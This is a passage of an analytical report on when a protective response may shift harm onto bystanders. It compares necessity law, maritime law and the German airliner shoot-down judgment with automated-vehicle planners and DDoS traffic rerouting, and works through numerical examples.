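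Neither *Whalley* nor *Arscott* was decided by which harm was greater. In *Arscott*, the Coal Authority gained some dry land and 32 homes flooded as a result, but it owed nothing. In *Whalley*, the railway may have saved its embankment, but it had to pay. A software designer who copied these rules would let a system block a threat at its own boundary but never pass on one that had got in, however much harm either choice caused. Such a policy would be easy to audit but could do a lot of harm.

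The common enemy rule is still good law, but it fits badly with the rest of English law on neighbours. Sutherland and Radley-Gardner trace the growth of a "measured duty of care", under which owners must take reasonable steps to stop even natural hazards on their land from harming others. In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1967), lightning set fire to a tree and the landowner left it to burn out. Wind spread the fire to a neighbour's land, and the landowner was liable because dousing the tree would have taken little effort. It is odd to hold someone liable for failing to act but not for building a wall that floods the house next door. Sutherland and Radley-Gardner ask whether owners might one day have to let a flood in if keeping it out would do more harm overall. Deka Chambers also thinks the Supreme Court may eventually modify the rule.

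### A treaty against transfers

The law of the sea has a much broader prohibition. Under Article 195 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), states that act against marine pollution must not shift "damage or hazards" from one area to another, whether directly or "indirectly", and must not turn one type of pollution into a different one.

This wording covers more than redirection. "Indirectly" could include displacement, for example when a state bans dumping in its waters and ships dump their waste off the next coast instead. Because the article includes "hazards", a state can breach it before any damage occurs. The article also bans transforming pollution, which resembles Graham and Wiener's categories of risk substitution and risk transformation.

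Read literally, Article 195 would forbid some sensible responses. Towing a leaking tanker from a crowded harbour to an empty stretch of sea transfers a hazard, even if it prevents most of the damage. Article 195 has none of the qualifications that make Article 194 more flexible. Under Article 194, states are to use the "best practicable means" within their capabilities and avoid "unjustifiable" interference with other states' activities.

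In its 2024 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that marine geoengineering would breach Article 195 if it turned one type of pollution into another. That test depends on the result rather than the motive, but it does not settle whether a large reduction in harm could justify a small transfer.

### Damaging the source or a stranger's property

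German law treats damage to property differently depending on whether that property is the source of the danger. Section 228 of the German Civil Code (BGB), in LawEuro's translation, allows a person to damage or destroy someone else's thing to ward off a danger that the thing itself poses, if the damage is necessary and not out of proportion to the danger. Lawyers call this defensive necessity. An example would be pulling down a neighbour's wall before it collapses onto a footpath.

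Aggressive necessity, under section 904, covers damage to the property of an owner who has nothing to do with the danger. The owner may not forbid the interference if it is necessary to avoid a present danger and the threatened damage is "unreasonably large" compared with the damage to the owner (translated in Messner-Kreuzbauer, 2024, *Tracing the Permission to Act in Necessity in the Germanic Tradition*). The owner can then claim compensation.

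The code protects an uninvolved owner more strongly than the owner of the dangerous object. It gives no exact figures, but suppose a danger threatens €10,000 of damage. Under section 228, a defender could probably destroy a dangerous object worth €10,000, since the loss would not be out of proportion. Under section 904, the same loss to an uninvolved owner would be far too high, although €500 might be acceptable.

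Messner-Kreuzbauer's examples of permitted acts include both redirection and new harm. In an Austrian case from 1937, guardsmen saved their own lives and a valuable printing machine by throwing a mail bomb into the empty outdoor restaurant next door. This was redirection, because they moved the same threat onto somebody else's property. A hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive causes new harm, because the cold did not threaten the cabin. German necessity law permits both kinds of act if they are proportionate. Messner-Kreuzbauer also lists an 1872 ruling on draining water onto neighbouring land among the older permissive decisions, but 12 years later an English court held a railway liable for much the same thing.

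This permission was controversial for a long time. Kant dismissed a right of necessity as an "alleged right", because no emergency could make a wrong lawful. Hegel replied that death destroys a person's capacity to have any rights, while damage to property injures only one limited part of the owner's freedom. The first two drafts of the Civil Code had no general rule for aggressive necessity. The drafters added one after the lawyer Rudolf Merkel criticised the omission, but they did not agree on its justification. Some thought the stronger of two conflicting rights should prevail, while others appealed to social responsibility. Both groups added that saving valuable property could have economic advantages.

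### Paying for a permitted transfer

Under section 904, a person whose property is damaged can claim compensation even if nobody did anything wrong. American law has a parallel in *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, a 1910 Minnesota Supreme Court case that Messner-Kreuzbauer also cites. A crew kept their ship tied to someone else's dock during a storm, and the ship battered the dock. The court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay for the damage.

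A duty to compensate neighbours in full discourages owners from passing on more damage than they avoid, provided that the owners can predict the damage and the neighbours can prove it. Suppose a flood barrier would save its owner £10,000 and cost the neighbours £50,000, a transfer ratio of five. The owner would gain from building it under the common enemy rule, but would lose £40,000 if required to compensate the neighbours. If the barrier instead saved the owner £50,000 and cost the neighbours £10,000, a ratio of 0.2, the owner could compensate them in full and still gain £40,000.

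Whalley also received damages, but whether a transfer is forbidden or permitted with compensation affects what the victim may do beforehand to stop it. The owner of the Austrian restaurant would have had no right to stop the guardsmen, whereas the railway had no right to cut its trenches. Messner-Kreuzbauer concludes that an owner sometimes has no right to keep others from interfering with their property, only a right to payment afterwards. To meet this standard, an automated system that moves losses onto strangers would need a way to identify and pay them.

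### Welzel's switchman

German law is much stricter when the harm falls on people. According to Messner-Kreuzbauer, anyone who kills, severely injures or endangers innocent bystanders commits a wrong, even if doing so saves a life. The person may have an excuse if the situation was desperate enough to limit their freedom of choice. An excuse can spare them punishment, but the act is still unlawful, unlike a justified act, which nobody may prevent.

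In 1951, sixteen years before Foot's article, the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel described a case that closely resembles the trolley problem, quoted in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023). A runaway freight car is speeding down a mountain towards a station where a passenger train is standing. A railway official switches the points and sends the freight car onto a siding, where it kills three workers, as he knows it will. Welzel thought the official was not culpable.

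Kirchmair warns against turning this verdict into a rule for machines. Welzel was asking whether the state should punish one person after an emergency, while a regulator has to decide in advance how a whole class of vehicles will behave. The warning seems right, and the difference between justification and excuse strengthens it. Designers have months to decide, so they cannot rely on the pressure of the moment, which may excuse the official.

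### The Aviation Security Act judgment

Germany's highest court has ruled on a law that approved such a choice in advance. Parliament passed the Aviation Security Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a 2003 incident in which a man threatened to crash a light aircraft into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. Section 14(3) allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use to kill people, if there was no other way to stop it. Only the defence minister or a deputy could give the order. Six people who often flew challenged the provision.

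The Federal Constitutional Court declared the provision void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. One reason was that the federal government had no constitutional power to use military weapons for disaster relief of this kind. More important for this report, the court held that shooting down innocent passengers and crew would violate their rights to life and human dignity. They could neither control the situation nor escape it, and the state would treat them as objects in an operation to save others.

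The Court said that the passengers would die "as a means to save others", using "means" more broadly than most of the philosophical debate does. Shooting down the aircraft would work just as well with the passenger seats empty, so the rescue does not require the passengers' deaths the way the footbridge case requires the large man's body. The Court objected to the state deciding on its own authority that the passengers would die.

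The government's defenders could argue that the passengers were "doomed anyway". If the baseline is that they would die in the crash a few minutes later, shooting the plane down adds very little harm to them and could save many people on the ground, so a calculation of expected deaths would strongly favour firing. The passengers are also affected parties, so killing them sooner is closer to aggravating harm than to redirecting it.

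The Court held that a person's life and dignity have the same protection however little time that person has left. It also doubted that anyone could know what would happen without intervention. A pilots' association had told the judges that interceptor crews can learn little about events on board and that a hijacker's aims usually remain speculative until the end. The cabin crew's organisation added that the situation could change within seconds, while messages were still passing between the cabin, the cockpit and the ground. In the Frankfurt incident, the hijacker had landed the aircraft after the authorities met his demands.

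If sensors and communications became much better, the evidence about uncertainty would matter less. The argument about dignity would still apply, so even a system that could predict the crash perfectly would have no lawful authority to kill the passengers.

The Court rejected several other defences of the Act. One was that passengers consent to being shot down when they board, which the Court called a preposterous fiction. It also refused to treat passengers as part of the weapon, because that would deny that they were human beings. The state must protect people on the ground, but only by constitutional means. The Court left open whether citizens might have to sacrifice themselves to save the state from destruction, because the Act did not address that kind of attack.

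Shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one carrying only attackers, would not violate human dignity. The attackers would suffer the consequences of their own choices, and they could save themselves by turning away. As in section 228, the law protects the source of a danger less than someone who is merely nearby. Even then, falling debris could kill people outside the aircraft's path, which would be redirection in the strict sense. According to statements the Court heard, the forces should not fire when debris is certain to harm people in a densely populated area.

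The judges did not decide how criminal law would treat a minister who gave the order anyway. An official might therefore avoid punishment for a decision that parliament had no power to authorise in advance. This is nearly the opposite of Stelzig's argument that the state may weigh consequences in ways that individuals may not. An action policy is fixed in advance, so it resembles the statute more than the minister's order. Kirchmair notes that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving cited the judgment to explain why those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

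## Automated vehicles and the choice between braking and swerving

A driverless car's motion planner, the program that chooses its path, usually decides between braking and swerving the same way it decides how to pass a parked van. It generates many candidate paths, estimates the danger of each and takes the one with the best score. Whether the car shifts harm onto someone who was safe therefore depends on what the score includes and on any rules that exclude paths beforehand.

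### How a planner picks a path

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich, describes a planner that works in four steps. It samples a set of trajectories from the car's current position and calculates each trajectory's risk to every road user. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, partly according to whether they keep risk below a set limit. It then calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest level that contains any. The car follows the trajectory with the lowest cost for a single time step, and the process repeats.

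Risk here means expected harm. To estimate the probability of a collision, the planner uses a neural network that predicts where each road user is likely to go and how uncertain that prediction is. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends heavily on how much the collision would change a person's speed. For someone with mass m and speed v who collides at an angle α with something of mass M and speed V, the change is

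Δv = M / (m + M) × √(v² + V² − 2vV cos α)

A car of 1,600 kg that hits a standing pedestrian of 80 kg at 10 metres per second changes the pedestrian's speed by about 9.5 metres per second and its own by less than 0.5. A second formula, fitted to American crash records, turns this into the chance of a serious injury:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(a − bΔv − c))

Here a and b are fitted constants and c depends on the point of impact. The researchers fitted the formula separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, and left out age, gender and property damage. A trajectory's risk to a given person is the highest value of probability times harm at any moment along it. Some risk always remains, because a car that avoided all risk would never move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

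Redirection becomes an option at the sampling step, when the planner generates a candidate path that avoids the people in the road but crosses the pavement. The planner does not mark this path as different in kind from the others. It then scores the path using a separate risk for each person, along with figures for comfort and progress.

### Four principles and a cap

If the planner finds a valid trajectory, it adds up costs for risk, comfort and progress. If it finds none, as when a collision is unavoidable, only risk counts. The risk cost combines four principles:

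Risk cost = b × T + e × E + w × W − b × F

The lowercase letters are weights. T stands for total risk, which the planner calculates as an average so that it doesn't grow with the number of people nearby. E, for equality, is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. W, for the worst-off, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. The W term draws on John Rawls's theory of justice.

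F is a deduction for responsibility. It is the sum of each person's risk multiplied by r, that person's share of responsibility, which can range from 0 to just under 1. To set r, the planner calculates the area that each road user could physically reach while obeying the traffic rules. A collision outside that area suggests that the person has broken a rule. Motor vehicles also get a small share of responsibility whatever they do, because their mass makes them dangerous.

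The deduction has the same weight as total risk so that the car never gains by endangering someone who is at fault. The formulas as printed do not quite guarantee this, because T is divided by the number of road users and F is not. With three road users, raising the risk to anyone whose r exceeded one third would lower the sum of the two terms. Dividing F by the number of road users as well would fix this.

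The fifth principle is a maximum acceptable risk. The planner may use a trajectory that exceeds this maximum only if it has no better option. For example, the planner would rule out a risky overtaking manoeuvre if the car could stay behind the cyclists.

### A tie between the road and the pavement

Suppose that pedestrian A is on a crossing and pedestrian C is on the pavement. If the car neither brakes nor swerves, A's risk is 0.6 and C's is zero. Braking leaves A with a 50% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.6, so A's risk is 0.3. Swerving removes the risk to A but gives C the same chance of the same collision. The planner's figures, excluding the car's occupants and with γ set to 1, are as follows.

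| Term | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk (T) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Equality (E) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Worst-off (W) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Responsibility (F) | 0 | 0 |
| Highest individual risk, for the cap | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The planner has no built-in preference for braking. If C were slightly less likely to be hit, reducing C's risk to 0.29, swerving would score better on both total risk and equality, and the car would mount the pavement. The calculation does not include C's starting risk of zero, because every term uses only the risks that a trajectory would produce.

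The responsibility term can break the tie, but it depends on fault rather than on the baseline. If A had run out against a red light, the planner would discount A's risk and favour braking. If A were crossing legally and C were cycling illegally on the pavement, the planner would discount C's risk and favour the swerve, even though C was just as safe to begin with.

An extra term could penalise any rise in a person's risk above the baseline, which would make the planner choose braking. However, the baseline would have to stay fixed throughout the incident. The planner starts again at every time step, and if it redefined the baseline each time as "carry on as now", C would soon count as an affected party, because a car that had already drifted towards the pavement would have C in its path.

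The principles can also conflict. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarise the debate over the Munich planner as a complaint that it takes some principles out of context and that these may directly oppose each other. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, responded to the planner by asking for "more precise legal rules, rather than mere ethical guidelines".

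For example, suppose two people are nearby and only one is in danger. One path carries a 1% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.9, and another carries a 50% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5. With equal weights and γ at 1, the planner scores the first path at 0.91 and the second at 0.88. It picks the lower score, so it would choose the second path, even though the expected harm there is almost 28 times as high. This happens because the worst-off term ignores probability. A larger γ can reverse the order. The Munich researchers deliberately left the weights and the cap for society to settle, which is reasonable, but who gets hit could depend on those choices.

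Their simulations used equal weights and could not test the responsibility term, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did. The comparison of risks covered only the 100 highest values for each group, since most of the others were close to zero. In the crashes that occurred, harm to other road users was about the same under the ethical planner and the selfish one. The researchers attributed this to an imperfect risk model and the small number of accidents. The evidence that the planner lowers the calculated risk to vulnerable people is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces their injuries.

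### Risk as other road users see it

The Munich planner calculates risk from the information available to the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues think it fails to account for differences in what each party can see and in how severe a crash would be for each. For example, a car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may have a clear view and calculate a low risk, while the other driver has hardly seen it coming. Severity can differ when a car collides with a truck. The criticism seems right about uncertainty but overstated about severity, because the formula for Δv already gives the lighter party the larger change in velocity.

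Their own planner can count risk in three ways. An egoistic setting uses only the risk to the car, an altruistic setting only the risk to others, and a collective setting the average of the two. They ran it on 683 scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions and the rest were merges and stretches of an American highway. There are hardly any good models yet of what other drivers expect a car to do, so the researchers assigned those drivers low, moderate or high uncertainty by hand. That made seven runs of each scenario.

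Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the cost for every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. It hardly slowed the car, which covered an average of about 52 metres at the T-junctions, compared with 52.3 on the egoistic setting. The altruistic setting did worst overall because it put a lot of risk on the car without consistently protecting others much better. The collective car also adapted to what others could see, merging into a narrow gap when they could predict its movements well and otherwise slowing down to wait for a wider one.

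These results suggest that a car can greatly reduce the risk it imposes on others while adding little risk for its passengers. But the percentages do not give a transfer ratio, since 8% of a large risk can be more than 22% of a small one. They are also averages, so a planner could achieve them while increasing the risk to a particular cyclist. As in the Munich simulations, the other road users did not react to the car.

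### Rules for evasive manoeuvres

Engineers can also exclude certain paths regardless of their score. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, published a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. A car that follows them should never cause an accident, though other people may still crash into it.

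Most of the rules are meant to keep the car out of emergencies. To find a safe following distance, for example, engineers assume the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only gently. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of half a second, acceleration of 2 m/s², gentle braking of 4 m/s² and hard braking of 8 m/s², the gap has to be about 40 metres.

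The last rule requires a car in an emergency to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. If braking were not enough, the car would have to swerve into an empty lane, but it could not swerve at C, however many people were in the road. The rule in effect bans redirection. Like the rule against passing on floodwater, it applies regardless of numbers, so it would forbid a car to break one cyclist's wrist to save five lives.

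UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets three conditions for an evasive manoeuvre, according to Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*. The manoeuvre must be at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users. It must not cause a collision with a vehicle or person in the car's predicted path, and it must not force a vehicle in the lane the car enters to brake unmanageably hard.

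The condition about collisions rules out redirection, and the one about hard braking guards against new harm to the driver behind. The condition that compares swerving with braking is more ambiguous. In the first worked example, total expected harm was 0.6 with braking and 0.4 with swerving, so the swerve passes if "safe" refers to everyone together. It fails if each person has to be at least as safe as under braking, because C is less safe under the swerve.

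The rules for fully automated driving are newer and more general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for such systems in June 2026. According to a United Nations treaty notice (2026), the new UN Regulation will not take effect in countries that object to it or decline to apply it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) identifies it as Regulation 185 and says it relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe.

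The forum dealt with a companion global technical regulation at the same time. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a draft under which the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and, when a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Neither requirement refers to who is in the collision. The ban on causing a collision seems to rule out steering at C, who would otherwise have been safe. But a manufacturer could argue that some collision was already unavoidable, and that hitting one person instead of two made it less severe. The draft sets no numerical standard to settle this, so much will depend on how regulators judge each safety case.

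The European Commission asks manufacturers to document that their systems pose no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users. This limits the risk to both groups but does not specify how a car may divide the remaining risk between them.

Hölzer argues that braking should be the default in a crash. To justify a swerve, the car would have to estimate the added risk to everybody nearby, including people it has not detected, and current systems cannot always count even the people in front of them. Leaving the road also adds the risks of unfamiliar surfaces, obstacles and rolling over. He also thinks that most such emergencies would begin with somebody breaking a traffic rule, so swerving to protect that person would often endanger people who had obeyed the rules.

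Hölzer works on automated driving ethics for Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate. A carmaker has an obvious interest in a simple rule that excuses it from weighing lives. Still, his argument fits well with Davnall's point that swerving leaves less grip for braking. Hölzer's argument is weakest when the next lane is clearly empty, but Regulation 157 already allows the car to move over in that case.

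### Equal risk reduction in advance

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) approached the problem through constitutional law. Rule 9 of its report prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by age, gender or physical or mental condition. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The rule forbids those involved in creating traffic risks from sacrificing uninvolved people.

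Being uninvolved is different from being unaffected. C, on the pavement, is both uninvolved and unaffected. A driver in the next lane who would have passed safely is unaffected but involved, because she brought a car onto the road. The last part of Rule 9 does not protect her, although the ban on offsetting might. It is also unclear whether pedestrians who step into the road count as involved.

The Commission allows some programming in advance because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. A rule that minimises casualties could be compatible with human dignity if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Such a rule would then have been in the interest even of the people it later harmed. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which injures a few people whom no one can identify beforehand but lowers the risk for everyone.

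We can use the first example, in which two pedestrians were in the road and one was on the pavement, to work out how much this argument permits. Suppose a person caught up in such an incident is in the road with probability q and otherwise on the pavement. Their expected harm is 0.6q if cars continue without braking or swerving, 0.3q if they brake and 0.4(1 − q) if they swerve.

| Chance of being in the road (q) | Run on | Brake | Swerve |
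|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

Braking halves everybody's risk, whatever their habits, so it meets the Commission's condition if "equal measure" means an equal proportion. Swerving is better than braking only for people whose q is above four sevenths (about 57%). For someone who mostly keeps to the pavement, swerving is worse than no response at all. The argument from randomly assigned places had the same limit, and so does vaccination, since someone who will never be exposed to the disease gains little from the vaccine.

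The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving did not accept that a car may sacrifice one person to save several in an actual emergency. It drew on the Aviation Security Act judgment and called any killing by an automated vehicle a wrong "without exception". Manufacturers would still not be liable if they had done everything reasonable to minimise the danger, just as they are not liable for every death that a faulty airbag causes.

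Kirchmair finds these passages confused. They are hard to reconcile by saying that the Commission judges a policy before anyone is in danger and an act once someone is. A policy of minimising casualties consists of such acts, and a programmer who writes it knows that some car will eventually carry one out.

The members reached no consensus on cases in which several people are already in imminent danger. They thought it "reasonable" to choose the course in which the fewest people die, but recommended further study. Suppose that three people are in the road and each faces a risk of 0.6. If the car can steer so that two of them are safe and the third still faces 0.6, the steering is mitigation, because nobody is worse off than in the baseline. This seems hard to object to. If steering instead makes two safe but raises the third person's risk to 0.9, it aggravates that person's position. The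 transfer ratio is then 0.25, the 0.3 of added risk divided by the 1.2 removed from the other two. A ban on offsetting lives seems to forbid this, while a duty to save as many people as possible seems to require it.

The Commission also considered whether a car should sacrifice its occupants to save others. In its example, a car on a hillside road comes upon several children playing and can avoid them only by driving over a cliff. A driver could choose to die for the children, but a programmer would be imposing that choice on somebody else. The Commission concluded that occupants have no duty to sacrifice themselves, so the car need not automatically put their safety below that of others. However, occupants must not save themselves at the expense of uninvolved people.

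### What German law kept

The 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving turned only part of this into law. In Kirchmair's translation, a vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

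Parliament left out the general ban on offsetting victims and the protection of uninvolved people, but it didn't add a duty to save the greater number. A manufacturer could therefore read the duty to reduce harm as permission to swerve at C, since that lowers the total expected harm.

A 2022 decree added a requirement that Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule", because it responded to remarks by a Mercedes official that seemed to promise priority to the people in the car. If a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people in traffic or uninvolved third parties, it must not give those people less protection than its occupants.

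This rules out the selfish planner in the Munich simulations, but it does not give outsiders priority, so a planner that weighed everyone equally would comply. It also covers only conflicts between the occupants and everyone else. The decree protects C from a car that swerves to save its passengers, but it does not address a car that swerves to save A and B, the case that the last part of Rule 9 would have settled.

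Kirchmair thinks that the law leaves manufacturers too much freedom and that rules for machines need to include numbers. He also argues that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights does not forbid programming a car to protect the larger group. One of his reasons is that a planner usually compares chances of avoiding harm, whereas an order to shoot down an airliner requires killing particular people. This difference weakens the analogy with the Aviation Security Act. But C still has a complaint, because a planner that raises C's chance of dying from zero to 40% has put C in danger for someone else's benefit.

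### Two collisions

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise later published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to that investigation, the taxi was travelling at about 19 mph and had hardly begun to slow when it hit her. It stopped, but its software mistook the crash for a side impact and made the car pull over out of traffic. The pedestrian was still underneath, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph before it stopped again.

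The pullover is a clear case of aggravation because, compared with leaving the car stationary, moving it severely worsened the injuries of somebody already hurt. Pulling over after a crash normally makes people safer, since a car standing in a traffic lane may cause another collision. The Ethics Commission had recommended that vehicles enter a "safe condition" on their own in an emergency.

The taxi's cameras briefly picked up the pedestrian's legs, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. A planner can assign risk only to people it is tracking, so changing the weights in a cost function would not have helped. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that the vehicles would stay where they were after a similar crash.

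The other collision happened on 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, California, when a child ran into the road from behind a parked SUV near a primary school. According to Waymo, its driverless taxi braked hard and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the car had lost at least seven eighths of it before the impact. Using its own model, Waymo estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

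Judged from the moment the child appeared, the braking was mitigation, because it reduced the harm to the child and, as far as is known, harmed nobody else. The US road safety regulator said that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars were nearby, so a swerve could easily have been worse. The regulator opened an investigation into whether the taxi had been driving carefully enough for a street outside a school at drop-off time, which cannot be settled by how well it braked.

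### Risk in ordinary driving

Neither collision involved a choice between two possible victims, which supports a common objection to this debate. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* that drivers rarely meet trolley problems on real roads. The Ethics Commission wanted engineers to design cars so that dilemmas would not arise. Money spent on better sensors and lower speeds near schools will probably save more people than a perfect rule for swerving.

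The objection works against dramatic cases, but planners also shift risk in ordinary driving. IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a summary of the Munich research, states that routine decisions about braking and distance already determine which road users face more danger.

In one of the T-junction simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, the car moved slightly to the right as an oncoming vehicle passed, on both the egoistic and the collective settings. This harms nobody if the right side of the road is empty. If a cyclist were there, it would be small-scale redirection, because the car would be lowering the risk of a head-on crash by moving closer to the cyclist. The risk from such shifts adds up, as in Goodall's example of the car between a truck and a smaller car. If each shift adds a one-in-ten-million chance of hitting a cyclist, a billion shifts would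 result in about a hundred cyclists being hit.

A related problem is how large a gap to leave when overtaking. Suryana and colleagues simulated a car stuck behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking was illegal. The car could stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. The researchers scored each option from the points of view of a policymaker who wants cars to keep to their lane, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants space and dislikes being followed.

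With equal weights for all three people, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. The driver was in no danger behind the cyclist, so a close pass creates a new threat to save the driver some time rather than redirecting an existing one. Equal weights, which sound fair, treated the driver's impatience as comparable to the cyclist's safety. The ranking changed considerably when the researchers altered the weights, so whoever sets them in a real car will also decide how close it passes to cyclists.

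## Cybersecurity incident response and where the attack traffic goes

A network operator who turns hostile traffic away can send it onto another network. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines together send a service more traffic than it can handle, so ordinary users' requests fail. The defender can filter out the hostile traffic, discard everything addressed to the target, or move the traffic to equipment with more capacity. Software often triggers the response, because an attack can overwhelm a service within minutes.

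### Filtering, discarding and moving

Filtering is mitigation when it removes only hostile traffic, but filters often catch ordinary users too. *Adaptive Distributed Filtering of DDoS Traffic on the Internet* (2023) describes the choice between blocking single addresses and blocking whole ranges. Blocking a range takes fewer rules and catches more of the attack, but it also drops more legitimate traffic. It is probably suitable in a severe attack, because the legitimate users in that range would probably have got no answer anyway and so lose little compared with the baseline. Blocking single addresses may be better when a range sends little hostile traffic and a lot of legitimate traffic. In a mild attack, blocking the range cuts off people whose requests were getting through.

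In blackholing, a provider tells its routers to drop every packet addressed to the target, hostile or not. In *Remote Triggered Black Hole Filtering with Unicast Reverse Path Forwarding (uRPF)*, a technical memo for network operators, Kumari and McPherson (2009) acknowledge that this does "complete" the attack, since the target goes offline. Blackholing makes things worse for a target that was already suffering in order to help other affected customers who share the provider's links.

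Suppose the target can still answer 40% of its users, while 50 other customers of the same size each fail to answer 20% of theirs. Blackholing cuts off the target's remaining 40% and restores the missing 20% for each of the others, so the transfer ratio is 0.4 / (50 × 0.2), or 0.04. This resembles shooting down the hijacked airliner, except that nobody dies and a website can come back online. It also matters whether the target requests the blackhole, and so accepts the loss, or the provider imposes it to keep the rest of its network running.

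When a defender moves traffic, the result depends on whether the recipient can cope with it. *Anycast vs. DDoS* (Moura, Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) describes commercial "scrubbing" services, which take in a customer's traffic, remove the attack and forward the rest. This is still mitigation, even though the threat moves to another company, because that company has agreed to receive it and has the capacity. The paper's main subject is a case in which traffic moved between sites that were less well prepared.

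### The attack on the root name servers

The root name servers sit at the top of the directory that turns internet names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root services, lettered A to M, from more than 500 sites. Most of the services use anycast, in which many sites share one address and the routing system sends each user to a nearby site. On 30 November 2015, a flood of queries hit ten of the 13 services for 160 minutes, and a second flood the next day lasted an hour. A-Root received about five million queries a second, more than 100 times its normal load. Moura and colleagues could not establish the motive.

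An overloaded anycast site can absorb the attack by staying up and dropping much of the incoming traffic, which keeps the flood away from the service's other sites. Or it can withdraw its route, which sends traffic from both users and attackers to those other sites. Moura and colleagues compare absorbing to an ordinary mattress, which compresses under a load, and withdrawing to a waterbed, which bulges somewhere else.

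The paper includes an example with three sites, which is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose sites 1 and 2 can each handle 10 units of traffic and site 3 can handle 100. Two groups of users reach site 1, each through a different internet provider, and there is one attacker behind each provider. Sites 2 and 3 have one group of users each. Ordinary traffic is small enough to ignore, and the two attackers are equally strong.

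| Strength of each attacker | Best response | Groups served if nothing changes | Groups served after the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None needed | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | Send one provider's traffic to site 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 40 | Send all traffic to site 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 80 | Send one provider's traffic to site 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 120 | Absorb at site 1 | 2 | 2 |

None of these best responses takes service away from anyone who had it. When attack traffic moves to another site, that site has enough capacity to handle it, so the response counts as mitigation.

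An operator who guesses wrong can make the harm worse. If each attacker sends 120 units and the operator moves one of them to site 3, that site fails as well. Its users lose service, nobody at site 1 regains it, and only one group still has service. A different mistake only redirects the harm. Suppose the attackers send 5 and 12 units, and the operator moves the stronger one to site 2. The group that stays at site 1 recovers, but the group at site 2, which had been safe, loses service. Two groups have service before and after the move, so a count of satisfied users would show no change.

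Operators usually lack the information to tell these situations apart. They cannot measure an attack that exceeds their capacity, the attackers forge their source addresses, and the effects of a route change are hard to predict. Moura and colleagues therefore call absorption a good default. Slides for a talk on the study, also called *Anycast vs. DDoS* (2016), recommend building capacity in advance, avoiding active re-routing during an attack, and expecting some loss each time. Hölzer argues for braking on similar grounds, because braking does not require the car to know who is on the pavement.

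The measurements come mostly from RIPE Atlas, a network of about 9,000 small probes that query the root services every few minutes. Losses ranged from about 1% for some services to 95% for others. B-Root, which had a single site, had the highest losses, followed by H-Root, which had two. Most K-Root sites kept operating, but the London and Frankfurt sites lost many of their probes. About 70 to 80% of the probes that left those two sites moved to Amsterdam, where the median response time rose from roughly 30 milliseconds to one second on the first day and almost two seconds on the second day.

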